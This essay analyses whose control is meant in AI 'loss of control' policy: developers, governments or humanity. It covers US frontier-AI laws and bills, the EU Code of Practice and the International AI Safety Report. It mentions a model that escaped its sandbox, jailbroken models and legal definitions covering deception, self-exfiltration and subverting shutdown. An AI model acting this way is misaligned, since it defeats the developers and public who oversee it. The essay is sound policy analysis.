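# Whose control is lost when AI is "out of control": developers, governments or humanity

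## What does it mean to control an AI system, and who can hold that control?

In AI policy and AI safety research, "loss of control" means that someone who could direct, correct or stop an AI system no longer can. Legislators, AI companies and researchers all warn about it, but they differ on whether that someone is the company that built the system, governments or people in general. The same event can be a loss of control for one of these and not for the others.

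Suppose a company's model does exactly what the company wants, and its engineers can predict what it will do, correct it, and shut it down within minutes. The model picks the news that a few hundred million people see each day. Those people have no say in how it picks, because no law covers it, no public body may inspect it, and no rival service exists. The engineers will say the system is under control, and the readers may well say it is not, without either group being wrong about the facts.

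Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe a smaller version of the case, in which a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. The model has what they call direct alignment, because it pursues its operator's goals, but it lacks social alignment, which would require it to account for the welfare of everyone it affects. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about feeds that keep people scrolling against their own deeper goals.

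Alignment concerns what a system aims at, while control concerns whether someone can steer it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may be able to keep a misaligned model in check with enough safety measures. Both terms leave open whose aims the system should share and who should be able to steer it.

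### Weights, and the people around a model

Much of the practical control over an AI system depends on who has a copy of its weights. A trained model consists mainly of these numbers, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it.

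With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents and lets people send requests over the internet. Every request goes through the company, which can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, tighten a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy, and that others can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent that uses other software, and pass the result on without the developer knowing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) traces this to the developer's loss of the interface between users and the model, which it needs to check who the users are, filter what goes in and out, and oversee where the model runs.

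Most of the control over the downloaded copy, though, has moved to whoever runs it. Whether the developer's deliberate release should count as a *loss* of control is a separate dispute.

Several parties are involved with any AI model. The developer, which European texts call the "provider", trains it. The operator runs the model or a product built on it, and the user gives it tasks. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on another firm's model, that firm is the developer, the bank is the operator and the customer typing a question is the user. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, and the terms vary. Korinek and Balwit, for example, use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they grant that different parties could do each of those things. The results also affect people who have none of these roles, such as a loan applicant whom the bank's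 model turns down.

### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on the subject for discussing loss of control without first explaining what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants.

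The qualifications exclude some cases. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the outcome, because luck is not reliable. Faster-than-light travel is excluded because it is not attainable. Chin and colleagues leave the required degree of reliability to the context and to whoever sets the goal.

In one framework, an entity sets a goal, and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a firm, a state or a loose group such as the community of mathematicians. A system need not be a machine. A delivery company's system, for example, consists of trucks, drivers, schedules and bonuses. The entity and the system can overlap, as they did when the United States government set the goal of a moon landing and supplied part of the workforce that achieved it.

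To be in control, on this account, an entity has to meet four conditions:

- **It can set goals and reset them.** A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport who books a later flight still gets the holiday. One who refuses to change the plan may lose it.
- **Its system has a working control loop.** The system senses what is going on, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again. A thermostat does this with a room's temperature. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post on safety engineering, has a similar list for controllers as different as a unicyclist and a government department, and it adds understanding, meaning some model of how the world will respond.
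- **It has enough capacity to meet disturbances.** Chin and colleagues use the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term, "requisite variety". A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however strong the heater. Capacity that the owner has but will not use does not help.
- **The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole.** They need not be identical. A driver who dreams of playing the guitar is no problem for the delivery company. A driver who steals the load is.

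The thieving driver also shows why Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The driver has set a goal and reached it, so the driver is in control and the company is not, at least of that load. If the company sends a replacement truck and the customers still get their parcels, it has lost control at a low level but kept it at a higher one. Nobody has or needs complete control at every level.

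### What a company, a government and humanity would each need

Control is easiest to describe for a company that develops AI. The company needs to be able to decide what its model is for and to change its mind by retraining or withdrawing the model. A public example came in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* pointed to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI had lost control of the model's containment, but it still controlled whether training continued,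 since it noticed the problem, decided to pause and did so.

Capacity is harder to judge from outside, and companies themselves misjudge it. Chin and colleagues describe Klarna, a payments firm that operates an AI assistant, which reportedly did the work of 700 customer-service agents. The assistant handled routine queries quickly, but service on unusual ones got worse, and the firm went back to hiring people. Air Canada lacked fit between the parts and the whole when its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. A company that fails to meet these conditions loses the power to make its product work as planned and, in the worst case, to stop it.

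To control AI, a government first needs a political system that can reach decisions. A deadlocked parliament cannot set a goal for AI, however good its inspectors are. The government then needs information about what models can do, a way to turn that information into binding rules, and officials who can enforce them. Companies hold most of the relevant information, so a government that learns of a pause like OpenAI's from the newspapers is poorly informed, whatever its legal powers. It also needs the capacity to act quickly. Chin and colleagues note that AI development has outpaced regulation, so harm can spread before any rule exists. Governments also act largely through others, chiefly the companies themselves, whose goals have to be compatible with the government's where the two interact. A government can lose the ability to have a model restricted or stopped even while the company's engineers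 can still stop it.

Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity is an awkward case because it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals mostly emerge from billions of people arguing with, persuading and imitating one another, though the United Nations has sometimes written down goals for humanity. Their best example of a control loop at this scale is the response to ozone depletion. People detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the bans, and the layer has been slowly recovering.

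Humanity's capacity has relied on variety among institutions, which do things in many ways and fail for unrelated reasons, so one shock does not bring them all down. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces. A flaw in one firm's models could then hit thousands of organisations on the same day. On the fit between individual and collective goals, they cite a 2023 field experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues switched on the algorithmic feed for users of the social network X. Users' political attitudes became more conservative, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, though no one had chosen it as a goal for society. If such effects accumulate, humanity would lose its say over where it is heading and its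 ability to turn back.

Humanity may not be the sort of thing that can be in control. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, would object even to saying that governments are, because they hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system, shaping its conditions and nudging it in a wanted direction is already control in their sense, though imperfect. That seems right for governments. For humanity, the ozone case is less convincing than it looks, because the agreement was a treaty between states and the states enforced it. Humanity acted through institutions, and without them it would have had little control in any literal sense.

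### Controlling the system and controlling what happens

"Control" is also ambiguous about what is being controlled, which can be an AI system or outcomes. Controlling an AI system means being able to make it do something, keep it from doing something, or stop it. Controlling outcomes means being able to get the things one cares about, such as a reliable food supply, friendships, or courts that can tell true evidence from false. Most definitions of loss of control concern the system, but Chin and colleagues start from outcomes. They observe that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

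People can have the first kind of control without the second. Suppose thousands of litigants use AI tools to make fake evidence. Each tool does what its user asks, and no AI has seized anything, but the courts have more material than they can check. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the disturbance has exceeded the capacity. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly concludes that systems that are each aligned can still form a harmful collective.

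A hospital whose scheduling software malfunctions has lost control of the software, but it can still treat patients if staff can switch to paper. Without a fallback, even a working off switch may be of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that retain the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. People who rely on being able to intervene need enough information to spot a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. Having a human approve each decision does not meet these needs if that person cannot evaluate the decisions.

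Chin and colleagues define loss of control broadly enough to include missed trains and lost elections. They conclude that such losses are commonplace and that what matters is whether one can recover. That is sensible advice for someone designing an institution, but the definition would be a poor trigger for a law on reporting incidents, which has to separate a rogue model from ordinary mishaps. Their framework is more useful for specifying whose control is meant, and over what, than for drawing that line.

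Control in this sense also doesn't depend on whether the goals are good, so a tyrant with efficient informers and obedient police is thoroughly in control. The older idea of "meaningful human control" is more demanding. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as having two conditions. The system's behaviour must track the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and at least one human involved in its design or operation must understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. This standard rules out some kinds of control that nobody should want, but someone still has to decide who the relevant people are.

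### Developer, government, society

In laws, company policies and research papers on loss of control, the party that loses control is usually the developer, a government or humanity. Individuals and operators can lose control too, but the texts differ over which of the first three they mean.

Developer control is a developer's practical ability to direct, monitor, change, restrict and shut down its own model. This control is technical and organisational, so a company can have it even in a country with no AI law.

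Regulatory reach is a government's ability to find out about a model, set binding rules for it, and have it restricted or stopped. Governments usually exercise it through the developer, so it often increases or decreases with the developer's control over the model. But the two can change separately, as when a new inspection law extends the government's reach without changing the engineers' control.

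Societal control is the ability of people collectively, through institutions that answer to them, to decide how AI is used and to change course. Elected governments are the main such institution, but societal control differs from government control because a government can use AI to restrict what its citizens may say. Chin and colleagues describe this as the government gaining control at the people's expense. The public could also exercise control outside elections. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the public have a say at several points while a model is being built, from data collection to the choice of objectives. The proposal would combine people's views using the tools of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many individual preferences into one decision.

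## Whose control do US laws and bills protect?

US laws and bills on frontier AI mostly protect the control of a private party, whether a model's developer, operator or user. They mention the public mainly as people who might be harmed. As of December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and three bills that deal with loss of control are pending in Congress.

California's SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces as codified, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York enacted its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the rewrite replaced the act's definition of harm with California's.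 Enforcement starts in January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the delay gives developers more time to prepare.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and publish safety plans and hire outside auditors from January 2028. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market but only a fifth of the population (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

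Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Two House bills followed on 23 July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which is pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

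| Text | Status, December 2026 | Whose control | What the model does | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developer or user | Evades control | Risk of mass harm; for loss-of-control incident reports, an actual death or injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Enacted; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
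| S. 2938 | Senate bill | Human designers or operators | Disobeys, exceeds its intended scope, pursues other goals or subverts shutdown | None, except in a clause on harm to humanity |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Developer or user | Evades control | Risk of mass harm; none for loss-of-control incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Developer or operator | Pursues an unintended goal outside testing | None |

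### California's wording and its copies

The main reference to control in SB 53 is in its definition of "catastrophic risk", the thing that large developers must plan for. The definition has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute materially to a disaster, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. And the model must do one of three things in that incident:

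- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. One type is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Injury to a single person qualifies, but property damage does not.

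Suppose a model escapes its developer and destroys $900 million worth of customers' data without hurting anyone. The entries on loss of control and on theft of or tampering with model weights do not apply, because both require a death or injury. The damage is also too small to count as a catastrophe. The developer would have to report the escape only if the model had used deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. That entry does not require a death or injury, but the deception must indicate a materially higher catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The entry protects only the developer's control, so a model that deceives its user does not meet it.

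The gap is partly the result of bargaining. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, lists the changes legislators made to the bill to answer opponents' concerns. One change limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

New York and Illinois copied both California's definition and its incident list. New York (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but neither state changed whose control the law protects.

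The FRONTIER Act is a federal near-copy. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds and covers a model "evading control of such developer or a user of such model". Its incident list differs because it includes "Loss of control of such model" without requiring death, injury or damage. The entry on stolen or altered weights has no harm condition either. The $900 million escape would count as an incident. On a literal reading, a test model that kept running for ten minutes after its engineers tried to stop it would also count.

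There is a good argument for leaving harm out, because a report on a near miss can lead to a fix before anyone dies. But the FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, and this entry does not specify whose control must be lost. The bill's rulemaking section covers the format and procedure of reports but not the meaning of the term. A cautious company might report every glitch and a less cautious one almost nothing, and both could defend their reading. The California wording is too narrow, but it is easier to apply because a company can tell whether someone was injured.

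Congress could make the choice between them for the whole country. Broadband Breakfast notes that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing their own new incident-reporting obligations. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month.

### Disobedience and unintended goals

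S. 2938 has a much broader definition, with seven alternatives. Four cover a system that acts against the instructions or programming of its "human designers or operators", breaks their rules, goes beyond the scope they intended, or pursues goals other than theirs. Two cover a system that changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization, or that subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The last covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

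Only this last alternative mentions humanity, and it is the only one that requires harm. It treats humanity as the victim rather than as a holder of control. The system must also be unpredictable, so the clause would not cover a system that harmed humanity in a way everyone had foreseen.

The other alternatives are easy to meet. For example, a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English has acted against an instruction. That would be an absurd reason to shut a system down, but S. 2938 uses the definition to gather data. The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely various "adverse AI incidents" are, including loss of control. Developers would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part, but not for a bad test result. A broad definition does little damage for this purpose,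 since the testers can sort what they find by seriousness.

Hawley and Blumenthal evidently worry about society's interests as well as the designers' control, but S. 2938 deals with those interests mostly outside its definition of loss of control. Its list of adverse incidents also includes threats to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence.

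The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control as a system pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Harm is required only for a separate kind of incident, in which unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Either kind would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown.

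The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which preceded the bill by days, began in such a test.

Short descriptions of the bill have been slightly inaccurate. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters article, summarizes the test as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's wording also covers the operator's intentions and does not generally require the action to be risky. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a duty on developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill places this duty on companies that run a system, offer it to others as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from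 it. Most large developers do all of this, but one that only licensed its model to a cloud company would have no such duty.

Intention is also harder to establish than injury. Users set most of the goals that a general-purpose model pursues, but the bill's definition does not mention users. If a customer asks the model to plan a wedding, no one at the developer intended that particular plan. The definition makes sense only if a developer that intends to serve its customers also counts as intending whatever they ask for within its rules. A court would then need to know what those rules were, and the developer writes them and can change them.

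### "Developer or user"

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act share the phrase "developer or user", which is ambiguous in a way that affects an ordinary kind of misuse, jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Suppose a user jailbreaks a hosted model and directs it step by step through an attack on a city's power grid, and more than 50 hospital patients die. The model has followed its user's instructions even though its developer had banned such help and trained it to refuse.

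This is a case of a model evading control if evading either of them is enough, but not if the model has to evade both, because the user was in control throughout.

Under SB 53, the case depends on the answer. The attack involved no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the user provided human oversight, so neither of the other two kinds of conduct applies. If the user had started the attack and left it running unattended, it would probably have counted as a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, whatever "or" means. The FRONTIER Act might avoid the problem in another way, because its weapons clause also covers help with cyber weapons if that help is not publicly available.

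English usage supports both readings of "or". The phrase "a driver who injures a passenger or a pedestrian" covers a driver who injures only one of them. But a dog that is "not under the control of its owner or handler" is controlled by neither, so the phrase doesn't cover a dog whose handler has it on a lead while its owner is at home. "Evading" has a negative sense, like "not under", and after a negative people usually take "or" to mean "neither".

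The purpose of the laws favours the other reading, on which evading either the developer's or the user's control is enough. Legislators wanted developers to plan for disasters, and developers should plan for the possibility that a jailbreak will defeat their safeguards. If the model had to evade both parties' control, the clause would not cover a jailbroken model that a malicious user was successfully steering.

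But counting either party's loss of control also has an odd result. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a user whose request is refused has, in a loose sense, lost control of the model. Suppose an emergency service uses a hosted model for dispatching, and during a flood the developer's safeguards make the model reject an unusual but correct instruction. If more than 50 people died as a result, this would count as a model evading its user's control, even though it happened because the developer's control worked. Perhaps "evading" implies slipping away rather than openly refusing, which would exclude such cases. SB 53's definitions do not settle this, because they do not cover "evading", "control" or "user".

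Alternatively, the phrase may mean whoever is in charge at the time. California's definition covers the development and storage of a model as well as its use and deployment, and a model in training may have no outside user. "Or user" might be there only to extend the clause beyond the developer's premises. The AI Kill Switch Act has wording of this kind, "developer or operator, as the case may be". This reading does not help much with a hosted model, though, because the developer sets the limits while the user sets the task, so both are in charge at the same time.

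For the jailbreak, the best reading seems to be that escaping either the developer's or the user's control is enough, mainly because the alternative would excuse a failure that only the developer can fix. Legislators could settle the question by writing "its frontier developer, its user, or both". If they don't, New York's new AI office can adopt regulations under the RAISE Act, but California has no equally obvious route. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, but that review does not cover the meaning of control.

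The other two bills do count the jailbreak as a loss of control. It meets S. 2938's definition because the model has broken its designers' rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act's because the model has pursued a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. But if the attacker is the operator, such as a firm that built a product on the model and then used it against the grid, then an operator did intend the goal, and the same attack may no longer meet the AI Kill Switch Act's definition. It would be strange for whether an attack counts as a loss of control to depend on the attacker's contract with the developer.

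### Private control and public harm

However one reads "developer or user", the control that is lost belongs to a private party, but the law exists to protect the public, and its harm threshold reflects that. The 50 people in SB 53 can be anyone, not only customers. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, and the RAISE Act has the same exclusion.

Combining loss of control with catastrophic risk works well when the two occur together, as they would if a model escaped from its developer and began attacking hospitals. It works less well when a developer loses all control of a model without creating a catastrophic risk, or when a disaster happens while the developer and the user are both in full control.

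Government control is almost absent from these definitions. Under the state laws, officials will learn about incidents and internal risk assessments that companies could once keep to themselves, but none of the six texts treats losing that access as a loss of control. For example, a large developer that failed to report a critical incident to New York would violate the RAISE Act and face a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Failing to report the incident would not, however, make the model any more out of control under these definitions.

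Legislators have practical reasons to start from the developer. A legal duty has to fall on someone, and a government can identify a developer and compel it to provide information, which it could not do with humanity as a whole. A developer is covered if it has trained a model using more than a set amount of computation, and stricter duties apply if its business is large enough. The FRONTIER Act would measure size by spending as well as revenue, so a company that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years could qualify with little more than $50 million in sales. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to disclose their addresses and main owners.

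The developer also has the evidence, such as test results and records of what the model did. In its findings for the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate says that companies study the effects of their own technology and that the public would benefit from seeing more of what they learn. Many companies already publish safety plans, but the Senate makes the case for compulsory disclosure because they don't do so consistently enough. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can and transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

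Finally, the developer can act, by retraining or withdrawing a model that it hosts.

A company that would have to report a problem has a reason not to search for it, which weakens the point about evidence. Outside auditors can help. California's legislators dropped a planned audit requirement from SB 53, but the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act include one.

### When the developer is the danger

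These are good reasons to put duties on developers, but they do not show that the developer's control is what the public most needs protected. A model that obeys a harmful developer is never "out of control" under such wording.

A cyberattack can kill enough people to pass SB 53's threshold and still fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk if humans supervise the model. Suppose the executives of an AI company order their model to cripple a rival's data centres and supervise every step. Hospitals that depend on those data centres lose their systems, and 60 people die. The definition excludes this attack because the model did not evade anyone's control, did not help with any of the four kinds of weapon the law lists, and acted under human oversight. The definition would cover the same attack if the executives had let the model run unsupervised.

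The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the attack either, because the developer intended the goal. The loss-of-control definition in S. 2938 would also exclude it, although the attack might still count as an adverse incident under that bill because it threatens critical infrastructure.

A defender of these laws can reply that the executives have committed serious crimes, which prosecutors can charge without an AI law. The RAISE Act expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. On this view, the clauses on evading control are meant for cases where nobody intended the harm and ordinary criminal law may have no one to punish.

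That reply is strong where the conduct is already criminal and the authorities find out in time. It is weaker for legal harm, such as a news feed that misleads people exactly as its owners wish. Prosecution also comes after the deaths, whereas large developers have to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them before anything goes wrong. They can leave any danger outside the definition of catastrophic risk out of those plans.

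Governor Pritzker had companies in mind when signing the Illinois act. The Daily Herald reported his warning that without such laws "a handful of actors" could evade accountability and leave ordinary people to bear the consequences. The act's definition of catastrophic risk, however, refers to evasion by the model. The act holds companies accountable through disclosure, audits and incident reports, but mostly for how well they manage the dangers it lists. Those dangers include a company's deliberate misuse of an obedient model only if the misuse involves one of the listed weapons or a crime the model commits unsupervised.

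Governments can also misuse an obedient model, and here the gap in coverage is deliberate. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York and Illinois laws do the same. In California, the exclusion was another of the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The states may have given up little, since they have limited power over federal operations anyway. That doesn't explain the exclusion in the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can bind federal agencies.

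The exclusion covers only lawful activity and does not extend to state or foreign governments. It could be hard to apply. If a model escaped its operators during a lawful military operation and killed civilians, the developer could argue that the operation caused the deaths, and critics could answer that the escape did. S. 2938 and the AI Kill Switch Act have no such exclusion, but under both, an agency's model would count as out of control only if it departed from its instructions or intended goals.

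## Whose control do European and international texts protect?

The main European and international texts describe control as something that "humans" or "anyone" can lose, whereas the US laws name a developer, operator or user. The broader words can make a definition cover fewer cases. If a system is out of control only when nobody controls it, the definition doesn't apply while anyone at all still does.

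### Which humans does the EU Code mean?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks specific to such models that could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

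Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control in terms of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes, but it does not define "humans".

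With a hosted model, usually only the developer's staff have all three abilities, so only they could lose all three. Users can direct the model to some extent, but modifying it requires access to the weights, and shutting it down requires control of the machines it runs on. Most members of the public can only close the app. An operator, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant, can switch off its own product, but the model keeps running for everyone else. The Commission can have a model recalled, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates from August 2026, but the developer would have to carry out the recall.

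Ordinary English supports a different reading. When historians say that humans lost the recipe for Roman concrete, they mean that nobody had it any more. Read the same way, the Code's definition applies when no human can reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. On this reading, the developer's staff matter only because they are normally the last people who could do so.

The two readings differ when someone outside the company takes the model. Suppose a criminal gang copies the weights and runs the model on its own servers. The developer's staff cannot shut that copy down, but the gang can shut it down, direct it and retrain it. Humans have lost control of the copy on the first reading but not on the second.

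The Code deals with theft separately, so its treatment of theft depends little on whose control it protects. Its glossary uses a single term, "(self-)exfiltration", for weights leaving secure storage, whether the model copies itself out or an unauthorised person takes them. The Code lists vulnerability to theft and leaks as a source of risk and requires developers to guard against both. Its possible "insider threats" include senior managers as well as spies and disgruntled employees.

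The question of whose control is protected matters more when the person directing the model has legitimate authority over it. An executive who smuggles the weights out is an insider threat. If the same executive openly uses the model on the company's behalf to mislead voters, a human is still directing it and the company can have it shut down at any time. The Code may well cover this as harmful manipulation, but it is not a loss of control on either reading.

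The Code also treats "concentration of power" separately from loss of control. It lists concentration of power, along with privacy, the environment and democratic processes, among the examples that companies draw on when they look for further systemic risks. Companies must consider it, but unlike loss of control, it does not automatically go through the full assessment.

### The developer as assessor

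Under the Code, the developer writes the scenarios in which a risk might arise, tests the model, sets the criteria for an acceptable level of risk and decides whether the model meets them. Independent evaluators normally run tests too. The developer may do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the developer's safety framework and its report on the model.

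The framework also has to describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision to go ahead with a model. This wording allows a company to answer that such input has no influence.

This arrangement favours the developer's reading of "humans", whatever the grammar suggests. A company can test whether its engineers can interrupt a model that is trying to avoid shutdown, but it has no comparable test for whether Europeans as a whole can still change course. It would also be poorly placed to judge that, since its own influence could be part of the problem.

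The group of assessors is also small. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting, who had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They worried that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to keep the focus on the frontier. If it does, the safety teams of perhaps a dozen firms will decide what losing control means in practice.

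### How "humans" got into the text

The wording goes back to recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles. The recital mentions, among the risks that international work had identified, unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, but does not specify whose intent. The Code cites the recital as part of the basis for its four risks.

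The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, called the risk "loss of human oversight" and described it as an inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI, which might then threaten public safety. It did not specify who would be unable to oversee the AI. The drafters explained that they had chosen risks partly by whether model developers could meaningfully assess them. Developers would have had trouble assessing a risk to society's ability to govern itself.

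The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based a sample safety framework mainly on it, in which the category is "Loss of control". The draft also noted that the commitments might have to distinguish intentional risks from unintentional ones such as misalignment, and might need adapting when weights are freely released, since developers then have different tools for managing risk.

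The final version of the definition adds a subject, "humans", and drops the word "oversee" from the second draft. "Humans" could mean anybody, so the final text broadens who holds control. It also makes the idea of control more technical, because a regulator or a parliament can exercise oversight, while modifying a model is mostly its developer's work.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted a European Commission press release that warned of "loss of control over the model" but did not specify whose control. The release did specify that the model's developer had to deal with the risk.

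### Outside anyone's control

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence, backed by 29 national governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It has no legal force, but researchers and officials often use its definitions. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code, so the two texts do not differ because rival groups wrote them.

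An early version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), discussed scenarios for how "society might lose control over AI systems". The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), dropped society from the definition, describing a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

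A model is outside of the developer's control if the developer cannot steer it, but to show that it is outside of *anyone's* control, one must also rule out everybody else. The criminal gang's stolen copy therefore does not qualify, and neither would a copy that a foreign intelligence service had stolen and was running competently. Somebody would still control the model in both cases, even though the theft would be a disaster for the developer and might put the public in serious danger.

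That distinction is sensible for planning a response. Police can arrest a gang, and diplomats can threaten a foreign state with sanctions, because people can be detained and have money and other things to lose. A model that nobody commands has to be stopped through the infrastructure it relies on. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies, and warns that even a contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices.

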